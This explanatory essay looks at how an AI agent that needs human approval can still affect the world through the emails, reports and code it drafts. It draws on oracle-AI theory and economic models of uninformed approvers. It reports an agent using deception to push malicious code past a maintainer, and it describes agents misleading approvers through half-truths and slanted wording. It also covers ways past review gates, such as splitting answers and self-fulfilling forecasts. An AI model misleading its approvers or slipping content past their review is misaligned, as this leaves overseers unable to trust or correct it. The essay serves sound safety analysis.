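# How an AI agent that needs human approval can still affect the world through the text it writes

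## How an agent without direct access acts through approved text

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that uses tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a code editor to carry out tasks with several steps. Some agents act directly, for example by sending a message or running a program. Others only draft an email, a report or some code, and nothing happens until somebody accepts it.

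A gated agent is an AI agent whose outputs take effect only after a person, or a check acting for a person, approves them. The approval gate is the step where someone accepts, edits or rejects an output. The approver is the person who makes this decision, and the output goes out in their name. The recipient is the person, computer or other AI model that then reads, runs or otherwise uses the output. Approved content is text or code that the agent wrote and the approver released.

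Whether an AI agent needs human approval to send email can depend on a user's settings. Until August 2026, Claude, the assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, could work in a user's Gmail account but could not send anything from it. It now can, as Schoon reported in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, and the user chooses whether it has to ask first. According to Anthropic's support page *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks by default. In Auto mode, an automated check replaces the person and holds back only what it flags as risky, and Anthropic warns that this check "can miss risky actions". Claude can also send email with neither human approval nor an automated check.

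When an agent drafts an email for a person to send, that person reads it first and can correct a figure or discard the draft. If the agent sends the email itself, the recipient may be the first person to read it. But if the approver sends the draft unchanged, the recipient gets exactly the email the agent would have sent without approval, and presumably acts on it in the same way.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, likewise argue that if an agent can earn money once a user gives a simple approval, its risks are similar to those of an agent that earns money alone. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it depends heavily on the approval being simple. They rank agents by the user's role, from operator (the user does most of the work) up to observer (the user can only watch or switch the agent off), with approver one step below observer. An approver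 in their scheme steps in only when the agent gets stuck or needs a signature on something consequential, while the approver of a gated agent must approve everything the agent puts out.

Developers mostly require human approval for actions. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents and found that command-line agents ask before they edit files or run commands, while some browser agents ask only before steps such as logins and payments. Staufer and colleagues also draw the usual contrast between chatbots, which often do harm when people act on what they write, and agents, which can do harm directly. An agent that needs approval has an agent's abilities but, like a chatbot, affects the world through people who act on its text. AI safety theorists have long discussed an extreme version called an oracle, which can act on the world only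 by answering questions. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, even an oracle is not causally isolated, because its answers reach the outside world.

### A comparison, an email and eight lines of code

In an invented but ordinary case, a company buys the 25,000 cartons it uses each year from a supplier named Birch. The purchasing manager is thinking of switching to a competitor, Alder. She gives her agent both price lists and both draft contracts and asks for a two-page comparison, a covering email to the finance director (who signs supply contracts), and a small change to the company's ordering software to match whatever the agent recommends.

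The manager reads a clear two-page comparison. Alder charges $4.10 a carton and Birch $4.60, so 25,000 cartons would cost $102,500 from Alder and $115,000 from Birch. Alder delivers in four days and Birch in six, and both allow thirty days to pay. These statements are all true, but the comparison omits a clause in Alder's contract that obliges the customer to pay for at least 40,000 cartons a year, whether or not it takes them. With that clause, Alder's yearly bill is $164,000, which is $49,000 more than Birch's.

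The manager reads the comparison and approves it. She reads the email, which recommends Alder and attaches the comparison, changes the greeting and approves it. She also approves the code, which is eight lines long, makes Alder the default supplier and does exactly what the agent's note describes. The finance director signs, the software places its first order a few weeks later, and at the end of the year an invoice arrives for 15,000 unwanted cartons.

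The agent sent nothing, signed nothing and ran nothing. Its text still reached the world, and it did so by three different routes.

One way an agent can act through text is by persuading the approver. Rejecting the text keeps it from everyone else, but the approver has already read it by then. The comparison persuaded the manager to choose Alder while she was reviewing it. If she had then rejected the document as too long and written her own, she would very likely still have recommended Alder.

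An agent can also affect the world through what a recipient does in response to approved text. The finance director has less information than the manager had. He sees an email signed by her and may reasonably suppose that she has checked it, so he might find it more credible than one signed by the agent. He may not know that an agent was involved. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of their 30 agents had no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI.

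The remaining route is through a machine that takes in the text. The ordering software runs the eight lines every night, and nobody has to be persuaded again. The machine can also be another AI model. Suppose the finance department has an assistant that summarises incoming documents, and next year an agent consults the summary to find out what Alder costs. The missing clause would be missing from the summary too, and nothing there would prompt anyone to go back to the contract, whereas the director could at least have phoned the manager with a question.

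### What an approver can inspect

When the manager decides whether to approve the text, she can read it and, if she takes the time, check the facts in the two contracts. She cannot check the text's effects because they have not happened yet.

Approval gates mostly show the user the text of the proposed action. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a typical arrangement in its documentation for people who build agents. The agent pauses before it carries out a function, and the user sees the function's name and the values that will go into it, then answers yes or no. For an email, the user would see something like "send", an address and the message. AWS also describes a fuller version, in which the application can run its own checks or change the values before continuing. Neither version, by itself, shows the user other material needed to check the message, such as page 31 of a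 contract.

Checking the facts takes time, which reduces the time the agent was supposed to save. If the manager reads both contracts closely enough to be sure that the comparison is complete, she has done most of the work of writing it. Effects are even harder to check, since she can only predict them. Code is a partial exception, because she can run it on a test copy of the system and watch what happens. Here a test would have passed, because the software would have ordered cartons from Alder, as intended.

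An obvious action is easy to stop because it shows itself in the words. A command to delete the customer database contains an instruction to delete and the name of the database, and an approver who knows nothing else about the situation can see that she ought to ask. (This is not true of all harmful code. A harmless-looking line can do damage because of the state of the system it runs on, and then the approver needs to know about the system.)

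An omission gives her nothing like that. If Alder's contract had contained no minimum purchase, an honest and complete comparison could have been word for word the same as the one the manager approved. Someone who inspects only the words must therefore judge both documents the same way, and will be wrong about one of them however carefully they read.

An experienced buyer may well notice the omission, because she knows that carton suppliers like minimum volumes and would look for the line. But she would be using knowledge she brought with her, so her approval is only as good a safeguard as her knowledge of what the text should include. Researchers who test AI models have the same problem. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks (standardised tests) for misleading output and found that all of them test for made-up content, while 18 per cent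 test for omission. They attribute the gap to the fact that a test for omission requires somebody to specify what should have been said.

A false statement is a middle case. If the agent had written $3.10 for Alder's price, the error would not have looked like one, but the manager could have found it by looking up the price. Checking the comparison she actually received would turn up nothing false. *Artful Paltering*, by Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, uses "paltering" to mean deliberately creating a mistaken impression with true statements, and distinguishes it from making false statements and from failing to disclose something. Whether the agent paltered or merely left something out depends on why it wrote what it did, which the manager also cannot see.

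A legal distinction may be more useful to her. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), a case about what companies must tell investors, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished pure omissions, where a speaker says nothing, from half-truths, which "state the truth only so far as it goes" and leave out a critical qualification. The Court held that the securities rule at issue covers half-truths but not pure omissions. The supplier comparison is a half-truth because it multiplies Alder's price by 25,000 but omits the clause that makes the total a bad guide to the bill. So the manager can start from each statement and ask what would have to be true for it to mislead her. If the comparison had not mentioned cost at all, she would have had no statement about it to start from.

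Text can also mislead without leaving anything out. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) asked 12 model configurations to summarise short lists of true facts, three in favour of a decision and three against. Some prompts were neutral, while others asked for a summary on behalf of an institution with a goal such as raising enrolment. The models kept nearly all the facts either way, but with a goal they tended to put the favourable facts earlier and use more favourable wording. An example would be calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900". Giannouris and colleagues conclude that checking whether all the facts are present may not detect this. Their result is mildly reassuring about omissions, although repeating six facts from a list is much easier than deciding which clauses of a long contract matter.

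Three terms help describe how well a gate works. The catch rate is the share of harmful items that the gate stops, which experimenters can measure by planting problems. The base rate is the share of all items reaching the gate that are harmful. If the base rate is 1 per cent and the catch rate is 60 per cent, then of every thousand items ten are harmful and four of those get through. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it includes overlooking a problem because the system failed to flag it.

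### Where harmful content comes from

The simplest explanation is that the agent left the clause out by mistake. According to Anthropic, for example, Claude reads the text of a Google Drive file but ignores embedded images, so it would miss a contract term in a scanned image. The agent may also have read the clause but failed to connect it with the company's 25,000 cartons.

The document could also be slanted because of how the model was trained. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. If the manager's request showed that she hoped to switch to Alder, a model trained this way might give her a document that supports switching, even if it had no goal of its own. Unlike random errors, which would favour Birch about as often as Alder, a slant pushes the same way every time, for every manager who uses that model.

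Or the agent pursued an aim, and the aim went better if the manager believed something false. Shi and colleagues set a fairly demanding standard for this. There must be evidence that the system has an objective, that it represents misleading the reader as a way to advance the objective, and that it chose the output for that reason. (An aim can also come from the people who deploy the agent, as with the institutional goals in the experiment by Giannouris and colleagues. In that case somebody ordered the slant.)

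Shi and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack the information, it may be agreeing with what the user seems to think, or it may have an objective that the user's belief serves. The text may be identical in all three cases. Shi and colleagues argue that one must therefore judge which explanation best accounts for the output, because the output alone is not enough to tell which is right.

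A manager who opens the contract finds the clause and can stop the document, whatever the clause's source. But the source affects what she can infer afterwards. Errors and slants do not depend on who is checking, so if she caught most of them last month, she will probably catch most of them next month, provided the model and the work stay much the same. An agent with an aim might write differently depending on what it expects her to check, so her past catch rate could be a poor guide. Shi and colleagues make the general point that the training data limits the misleading output that arises as a side effect of training, while only the model's capabilities limit deception in pursuit of an objective.

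Most of the evidence about approved content concerns errors and slants. The worry about catastrophe is that a very capable agent that needs approval for everything it does could still pursue aims its overseers do not share, through text they approve one piece at a time. Evidence on that is thinner and comes largely from tests. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, which Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project and used deception to try to win a maintainer's approval. The institute had given its agents open internet access and switched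 off some safety filters, so the episode is a poor guide to how often such attempts occur in ordinary use. The maintainer caught the code and refused it, but open-source maintainers have reason to be wary of code from strangers, and a purchasing manager has much less reason to be wary of a comparison she asked for herself.

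## The theory of AI systems that only give answers

An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, which makes it the extreme case of an agent that needs human approval to act. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom asked whether this restriction would make a highly intelligent system safe. If an oracle's goals differ from its users' goals, it can pursue its own through its choice of answers, even when it is perfectly confined, with no network connection and no way to tamper with its own hardware.

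Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom nevertheless conclude that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". It might be safer because a person who must carry out every step can refuse one, or delay it long enough to learn something that changes her mind.

It is hard to study directly how much an oracle could achieve through its answers. In informal role-play games called "AI box" experiments, one person plays the oracle and tries to persuade another, who plays its supervisor, to release it. Armstrong and O'Rourke note in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) that the oracle's player won surprisingly often. The games are weak evidence because they were few and uncontrolled, both players were human, and a supervisor in a game loses nothing real by giving in.

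Armstrong and O'Rourke analyse incentives, starting from a deliberately pessimistic assumption. Their oracle receives a question and picks the available output with the highest expected reward. At least one output would eventually lead people to release the oracle, and release brings the highest possible reward, so the oracle picks that output. This conclusion follows from the assumptions and is not evidence of how any existing model behaves. The set-up lets Armstrong and O'Rourke ask which rules for assigning reward would remove the incentive to pick the harmful output, and they propose two.

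### Rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads the answer

The counterfactual oracle gives its answer before anybody sees it, and a random draw then decides what happens. Usually the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only afterwards read the answer. Once in a while the system hides the answer from everyone for good, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automated checker then waits for the real outcome, compares the stored answer with it, and rewards the oracle for being close. In symbols, the reward is

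R = I_E S(F, o)

F is the quantity the oracle is asked about, such as a company's share price in three months, and o is the oracle's output. S(F, o) is a score for how well the output matched the outcome. I_E equals 1 if the erasure, E, happens and 0 if it does not. The reward, R, therefore equals the score if the erasure happens and zero otherwise.

The score has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the value it actually expects. A common example is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². Suppose a share price is equally likely to end at 10 or at 20. A forecast of 15 always loses 25 points, while a forecast of 10 loses either 0 or 100 points, for an average of 50. The best forecast is 15, the expected value of the price, E(F).

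With the switch in place, the oracle's best answer becomes E(F | E), the expected value of F given that the erasure happens. (The first E stands for "expected value" and the second for the erasure.) The oracle gets no reward when its answer isn't erased, whatever the answer is, so only the erased cases affect its choice. Nobody reads the answer in those cases, so it cannot influence F, and the oracle cannot increase its reward by influencing people.

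*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result by diagramming which variables affect which. The actual state of the world has no effect on the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, builds a counterfactual oracle by another method. The designers deliberately alter the system's model of the world, the system works out its best output in the altered model, and it then gives that output in the real world.

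The guarantee holds only if the checker can score the answer without help and nobody can manipulate the checker. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, somebody still has to try the treatment after the answer is erased, or there is nothing to score. Users must also not ask a second oracle the same question after the first oracle's answer is erased. Otherwise, the first oracle's best answer would describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's forecast.

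### How a forecast can make itself true

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a toy problem with 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees a forecast, company number *i* makes a profit of 26 − *i*, so company 20 makes 6. If the forecast is public, investors and consumers react to it, and the profit becomes 0.7 times the undisturbed profit plus 0.6 times the forecast. A small neural network learned from erased cases only, and its error in those cases fell to zero. For company 20 it would answer 6. When that forecast is public, though, the company makes

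0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8

The network's error in public cases never went away, since it was forecasting profits in a world without forecasts.

Another forecast for company 20 would have been exactly right. Call it *p*. To come true after publication, it must equal the profit it produces:

p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p

0.4p = 4.2

p = 10.5

If the oracle publishes 10.5, the company makes 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. An auditor who compared forecasts with results would find the forecast of 10.5 exactly right and the forecast of 6 off by 1.8. Yet the forecast of 10.5 raised the profit by 4.5, compared with only 1.8 for the forecast of 6. Here the more accurate forecast changed the outcome more, so checking forecasts against results does not guard against influence.

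A forecaster can also arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast without having a goal. An analyst might publish a forecast of 6, see a profit of 7.8, and from then on forecast the previous year's result. If profit would have stayed at 6 without the forecasts, they run 6, 7.8, 8.88, 9.53 and so on towards 10.5. Each forecast is more accurate than the last but moves profit further from 6.

The forecast that scores best under a proper scoring rule need not come true. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that for every strictly proper rule (one under which only the honest report scores best), there are cases where the highest-scoring forecast is not self-confirming, even though exactly one self-confirming forecast exists.

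Squared error rewards honest forecasts when they don't affect the outcome, but when they do, a false forecast can score better. Suppose the chance that a project finishes late is 20 per cent plus half of whatever chance the forecast gives, because a team that expects a delay relaxes. A forecast of 40 per cent makes the real chance 40 per cent, so it is accurate, and its average squared error is 0.24. A forecast of zero lowers the real chance to 20 per cent, so it is false, but its average squared error is only 0.20 because the outcome is more predictable.

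Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if announced. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. Announcing either 10 per cent or 90 per cent would make that figure correct, so an oracle that reports only truths could give either answer. Its choice helps decide what happens to the company, but the founder's question gives it no basis for choosing.

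Heitzig also objects to counterfactual questions because someone who has read the answer is no longer in the world where nobody read it. An investor who sees the forecast of 6 for company 20 would presumably like to know about the 7.8. Heitzig regards influence as the point of consulting an oracle and would remove only the oracle's choice between self-confirming answers. The oracle would instead report a range set by a fixed mathematical rule. For simple questions about probability, under a mild assumption, the range runs from the probability if the oracle gave no information to the one that repeated forecasting would settle on. Applied to company 20, the rule would give a range of 6 to 10.5. This leaves the oracle with nothing to choose but gives the investor a less precise answer.

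### Allowing only a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits what the oracle can output. The operators draw up a list of answers that they know or strongly suspect to be safe, and the oracle must pick one. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For a longer list, the operators could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only messages shorter than that.

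People read this oracle's answers before it is rewarded, so self-fulfilling forecasts are possible again. Suppose the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the question is which share will do best next week. At the end of the week, the operators score the answer by that share's rank, from 1 for the best share down to 0 for the worst. If investors buy whatever the oracle names, its answer may be enough to make that share perform best.

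Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". They define this by adding a blank answer to the list, meaning that the oracle gives no output. A question is top answer preserving if the answer that would be best after a blank also earns the highest reward when the oracle gives it. Suppose the oracle is asked which share will rise most, and shares A, B and C would rise by 5, 4 and 1 per cent after a blank. If naming a share adds half a point to its rise, naming B brings it to only 4.5, so A is still the single best answer and the condition holds. If naming a share adds two points, naming B brings it to 6, above A's 5, so "B" becomes as good an answer as "A" and the condition fails. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

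The reward must also cover only one answer at a time. Otherwise the oracle could gain from a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Several oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose the operators are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each half is one of 32 safe messages, but the reader sees one of 1,024 combinations, which nobody has vetted. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the split safe only if the operators can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

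This applies directly to approval gates, which mostly present one item at a time. Programmers know the problem can arise by accident. For example, two parts of a program might both check that a payment is within its limit. One proposed change removes the first check because the second exists, and another removes the second because the first exists. A reviewer who compares either change with the current program will find it sound, but if both go in, no check remains. A reviewer who always looks at changes separately could miss this every time.

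### What the two designs would cost a drafting agent

Both designs have drawbacks that are tolerable for forecasting questions but much more serious for an agent that drafts emails, reports and code. The counterfactual oracle's answers are occasionally erased, and it learns slowly because it learns only from those cases. The low-bandwidth oracle can answer only questions whose possible answers fit on its list.

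A counterfactual score is of little use for an email, because an email is meant to produce a reply, a decision or a meeting, and none of these happens if nobody reads it. A checker could still verify the facts in the unread email, but could not tell how well it would have served its purpose. The score works slightly better for a report, because a checker can compare the report's forecasts and figures with what happens later. But it does not cover what the report selects and emphasizes, and selection was the problem with the carton comparison.

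Code suits the counterfactual design best of the three, because an automated system can run a program in a test environment, score the result and delete the program without a person seeing it. But the score reflects only what the tests check.

Restricting the agent to a short list would be easy if it only had to choose among letters that people had already written, as some customer service departments do. But suppose the agent drafts a two-page report of forty sentences and has just two acceptable ways to write each one. That makes about 1.1 trillion possible reports. Nobody can vet that many in advance, so the approver has to judge the one version in front of her.

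Armstrong and O'Rourke let the low-bandwidth oracle answer questions with no obvious right answer, such as which research project to fund. The users fund the project it names and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, which they may judge entirely subjectively. Rewarding an oracle for impressing its users is acceptable here because it can only name a project from a list the operators have vetted. The same reward is harder to justify for a drafting agent, which controls every sentence its judges read.

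### Systems with no stake in the answer

Both designs assume that the oracle is trying to get something, and ensure that it gains nothing by manipulation. The best reply to the whole worry is that an oracle need not be trying to get anything. A powerful agent is dangerous because it selects its outputs for their results. If people change how they will respond, the agent changes its outputs to reach the same result. A true oracle's outputs depend on some standard such as truth, so they stay the same whatever people plan to do with them. They still affect the world, as a thermometer reading affects what people wear, but they are not chosen to bring about any particular result.

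This suggests a test, at least in principle. Keep the question fixed, change what the reader will do with the answer, and see whether the answer changes. (In the company example even an honest forecast may change, because the reader's reaction alters the facts, so the test works properly only where the answer does not affect what it describes.)

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set out to build a system that only gives answers, which they call Scientist AI. Its world model generates causal theories that might explain the available data and weights them by how well they fit and how simple they are. Its inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and gives the probability that the answer is true, averaging over the theories. The system distinguishes whether someone wrote a sentence from whether the sentence is true, so it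 need not imitate the people whose writing it learns from. It keeps no memory between questions. In principle, every well-formed question has exactly one correct probability given the data and the starting assumptions, so the system has no freedom to choose an answer for its effects.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in their proposal. A trained network only approximates the correct probability. A question that assumes something impossible has no single correct answer, so any number would do. A system rewarded for long-run accuracy might gain by making the world more predictable, and self-fulfilling forecasts could give even a pure predictor a choice of which forecast to make. In response, they fix the training objective in advance so that the system's effects on the world don't feed back into its training. They also suggest asking what would happen if the answer had no influence.

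Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They reason that very few of the predictors that fit the training data about equally well would cause serious harm, because serious harm requires many errors in the same direction. They prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of fit, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. As a hypothetical example, if the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by at most a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that both the share and the factor are small, mainly because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its predictions, but they have not measured either in a working system.

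In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky objects that a powerful optimiser without human values is frightening "even if it only 'wants to answer questions'". This is a good objection to putting an agent in a box and telling it to answer questions, but a weaker one to a predictor that has no goals, if people can build one. The disagreement therefore depends on whether training can produce a very capable predictor without also producing something that pursues goals, and the theory does not settle that.

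### Whether the reply covers drafting

Suppose that Scientist AI works exactly as its designers hope, and a manager asks it for a two-page comparison of suppliers. Unlike a probability, which has one correct value, the comparison could be written in a vast number of ways using only true statements. Every statement in the carton comparison was true, as was every statement in the many better comparisons the agent could have written. Some true versions would lead the manager to sign with Alder and others to stay with Birch, so the choice between them has to depend on something other than truth.

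The obvious criterion for choosing a draft is usefulness. For each possible draft, one could ask the predictor how likely the reader is to be satisfied or to decide well, and then send the draft with the highest probability. The predictor's answers would still be honest, but the combined system would select text for its predicted effect on a person, which, according to the reply, an oracle would not do. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that asking the system for plans of action could bring back some agency, and that picking high-probability plans might amount to maximising a reward. The same danger arises if somebody asks what program a robot should run to reach a goal and then installs the answer.

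Current drafting agents are even further from the ideal. A language model that has only learned to predict text is not goal-directed in Bengio and colleagues' sense, but training on people's ratings usually gives it goals. According to the 2026 paper, such training rewards outputs for their effect on the evaluator, and so pushes the model towards outputs that steer the evaluator. Experiments are needed to determine whether this pressure produces misleading reports. But a drafting agent trained on approval has an incentive to influence its evaluator, and the absence of that incentive was supposed to make an oracle safe.

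The reply applies better to some drafting tasks than to others. If the manager asks only for the yearly bill under each contract at 25,000 cartons, the answers are $164,000 and $115,000 however the agent phrases them. The reply also applies better when the manager sets a standard for what to include. An instruction to list every clause that could change the bill by more than 5 per cent would have required the agent to mention Alder's minimum purchase. The reply applies least well to an email meant to win over the finance director, because the only standard for that email is its effect on him.

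Scientist AI might therefore be more useful for checking an agent's proposals than for writing them. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch while the predictor forecasts the likely consequences. The patch may be long and the agent may have goals of its own, but the predictor only outputs a probability of harm, and the system blocks the patch if that probability exceeds a limit. In the carton case, someone could have asked for the probability that switching to Alder would cost more than staying with Birch, and a good predictor with both contracts would have given a probability close to 1.

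The 2026 safety argument does not fully establish that a gate like this is safe. It covers the predictor but not the agents that people build around it. It also leaves out isolated honest mistakes, because it concerns harms that require many coordinated errors. A company can lose $49,000 through one missing clause, and a predictor with no goals could miss that clause if, for instance, somebody gave it the price list without the contract.

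## Economic models of an approver who knows less than the proposer

People often have to approve proposals from others who know more than they do and want something different. Several economic models of this situation show that an approver can keep her veto and still lose control of the outcome, because she lacks information or alternatives, or because the proposer chooses what to investigate. The approvers in these models are careful and sceptical, and the proposers do not need to lie.

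### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A company's top executives, for example, have the right to turn down a division's project but often rubber-stamp it.

Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and a subordinate, who looks for projects and recommends one. They can carry out at most one project. The projects all look alike at first, and some are bad enough that neither person would choose one at random. The principal's favourite project would earn her a profit of B. The subordinate's favourite would give him a private benefit of b, such as easier work or a better career. If they carry out his favourite, she gets αB on average, and if they carry out hers, he gets βb. α and β lie between 0 and 1 and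 measure how closely their interests agree. If α is 1, his favourite is as good for her as her own.

Both people study the projects. The principal learns all the payoffs with probability E and otherwise learns nothing, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Studying costs them effort, which the model writes as g_P(E) for her and g_A(e) for him. If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite, whatever he recommends. If only he is informed, she accepts his proposal, because it is worth αB to her on average and doing nothing is worth zero. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Her expected result is therefore

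u_P = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

Suppose the principal is informed with probability 0.1 and the subordinate with probability 0.9. She decides for herself in 10 per cent of cases and follows his proposal in (1 − 0.1) × 0.9 = 81 per cent. He has real authority in that 81 per cent, even though she could overrule him every time. In the other 9 per cent, neither knows enough to act.

Whether this harms her depends on α. If B is 100, these are her results before she subtracts the cost of her own effort, with e held at 0.9:

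| Agreement of interests (α) | Principal informed 10% of the time | Principal informed 50% of the time | Gain from being better informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 95 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 72.5 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 18.1 | 54.5 | 36.4 |

A principal gains a lot from checking a subordinate she can hardly trust, but very little if she can fully trust him, so rubber-stamping is then a sensible way to save time. In the model, she knows α and adjusts her effort to it. If she overestimated α, she would check too little, and because she would rarely be informed, she would have few chances to notice the mistake.

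How often a principal rejects proposals does not show how much control she has. Suppose only two projects are worth considering, and α is the chance that she and her subordinate prefer the same one. She overrules him when both are informed and they disagree, which happens with probability Ee(1 − α). This is 4.5 per cent both when E = 0.1, e = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and when E = 0.5, e = 0.9 and α = 0.9. But in the first case she ends up with a project she would not have chosen 40.5 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent in the second. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates as one measure of real authority, but they warn that subordinates may not propose projects they expect to be rejected. How often people reject an AI agent's plans or individual commands is ambiguous in the same way.

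An overloaded manager loses control to her subordinates even if nobody intends it. Suppose she is informed about 40 per cent of cases when she has one subordinate, but only 10 per cent of each subordinate's cases when she spreads the same attention over four. If each subordinate is informed about 90 per cent of their own cases, the share of cases decided by subordinates' proposals rises from 54 to 81 per cent.

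Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose a project earns money only until a rival product appears, and checking delays the start. With α = 0.5, the principal earns half the full profit if she approves at once, so each week of checking costs her half a week's full profit. Suppose also that a week of checking has a 10 per cent chance of showing her the better project, which would earn her the other half for all the remaining weeks. Ignoring interest, Aghion and Tirole's principal approves without checking unless the rival is more than ten weeks away, or more than forty weeks away if α is 0.8.

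The veto can also make the subordinate less forthcoming. He may know something that would make her own study easier, but once she is informed, she picks her favourite rather than his. In the model, he gains from helping her only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.9, her favourite must give him more than 90 per cent of what his own would.

An uninformed approver can still avoid the worst project if the proposer can prove what he is proposing. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other person can verify at once and at no cost, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. Suppose one of the projects the proposer might favour would lose the approver money. If the information is hard, she can refuse to approve anything until he shows her that his proposal is not that project, though she still may not get the best one.

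### Take-it-or-leave-it offers

An approver can do badly even when fully informed. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models referendums on public spending, such as votes on school budgets. An official proposes an amount, and voters, who know exactly what they are voting on, accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the official does not control. The official wants as much spending as possible, perhaps sincerely believing that schools need it.

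In a version with a single approver instead of voters, her ideal amount is 50, the fallback is 20, and she dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If she rejects the proposal, she ends up 30 below her ideal. A proposal of 80 is 30 above it, which is no worse, so she will accept anything from 20 to 80. A proposer who wants the largest amount asks for 80 and gets it, which leaves her no better off than if she had rejected it.

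She will accept more when her fallback is worse. With a fallback of 40 she accepts up to 60, and with a fallback of zero she accepts up to 100. If the fallback is 50 or more, she rejects every increase. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a town that votes on replacing a bridge. Voters will approve a more expensive new bridge if the old one is more decrepit, although the old bridge's condition has no bearing on how large the new one should be.

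Requiring approval for everything can therefore leave the approver worse off, a result Romer and Rosenthal call "seemingly perverse". If the proposer may spend 40 without asking, rejecting a proposal leaves spending at 40, and the final amount is 60. If every unit needs approval and rejection means no spending, the final amount is 100. Romer and Rosenthal made this point against "zero-base budgeting", a plan to make US government programmes justify their whole budget again every few years. Legislators could hardly let an essential programme go to zero, so its agency could use that threat to obtain more.

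If the approver can amend the proposal, she can change 80 to 50, her ideal, and the fallback no longer matters. This assumes that amending takes no effort. If the effort is as bad for her as a result 10 away from her ideal, she will accept any proposal between 40 and 60, which is still much better for her than 80.

Competition between proposers can have the same effect. If one proposer wants high spending and another wants low, and the approver takes whichever offer is closer to 50, each has a reason to move towards 50. Romer and Rosenthal contrast their model with the standard picture, in which two candidates compete for votes and end up offering what the median voter wants. A right to ask for alternatives is worth less to the approver if the same proposer writes them all, because that proposer still decides what the approver can choose from.

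Repeated proposals can also be a problem when there are several approvers. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, modelled a legislature whose agenda setter makes a series of proposals, each starting from whatever the last vote left in place. Under a condition on preferences that holds in many settings, the setter gets its favourite outcome from any starting point, even though the voters look ahead. The result depends on votes among people who want different things. A single approver with consistent preferences can always refuse a series of steps that would leave her worse off than where she started.

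A reviewer who rejects an AI agent's draft usually has to write the text herself or go without it. That threat is mild when she has plenty of time but becomes serious just before a deadline. It may also grow over time if the people in an office stop writing their own reports and get worse at it. However, most reviewers can edit a draft, while Romer and Rosenthal's voters cannot edit a proposal. Rosenthal (1990), in *The Setter Model*, later described the model as putting "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. Its lesson for gated agents is narrower than the 80 suggests, and applies mainly to text that people can only accept or reject, such as a long program that the approver could not rewrite.

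### Persuasion without a false statement

*Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by Kamenica and Gentzkow, shows that insisting on honest evidence is not enough to protect an approver if the proposer chooses how to gather it.

A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She considers both errors equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation, for example by choosing which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows the design, and the prosecutor must report the result truthfully.

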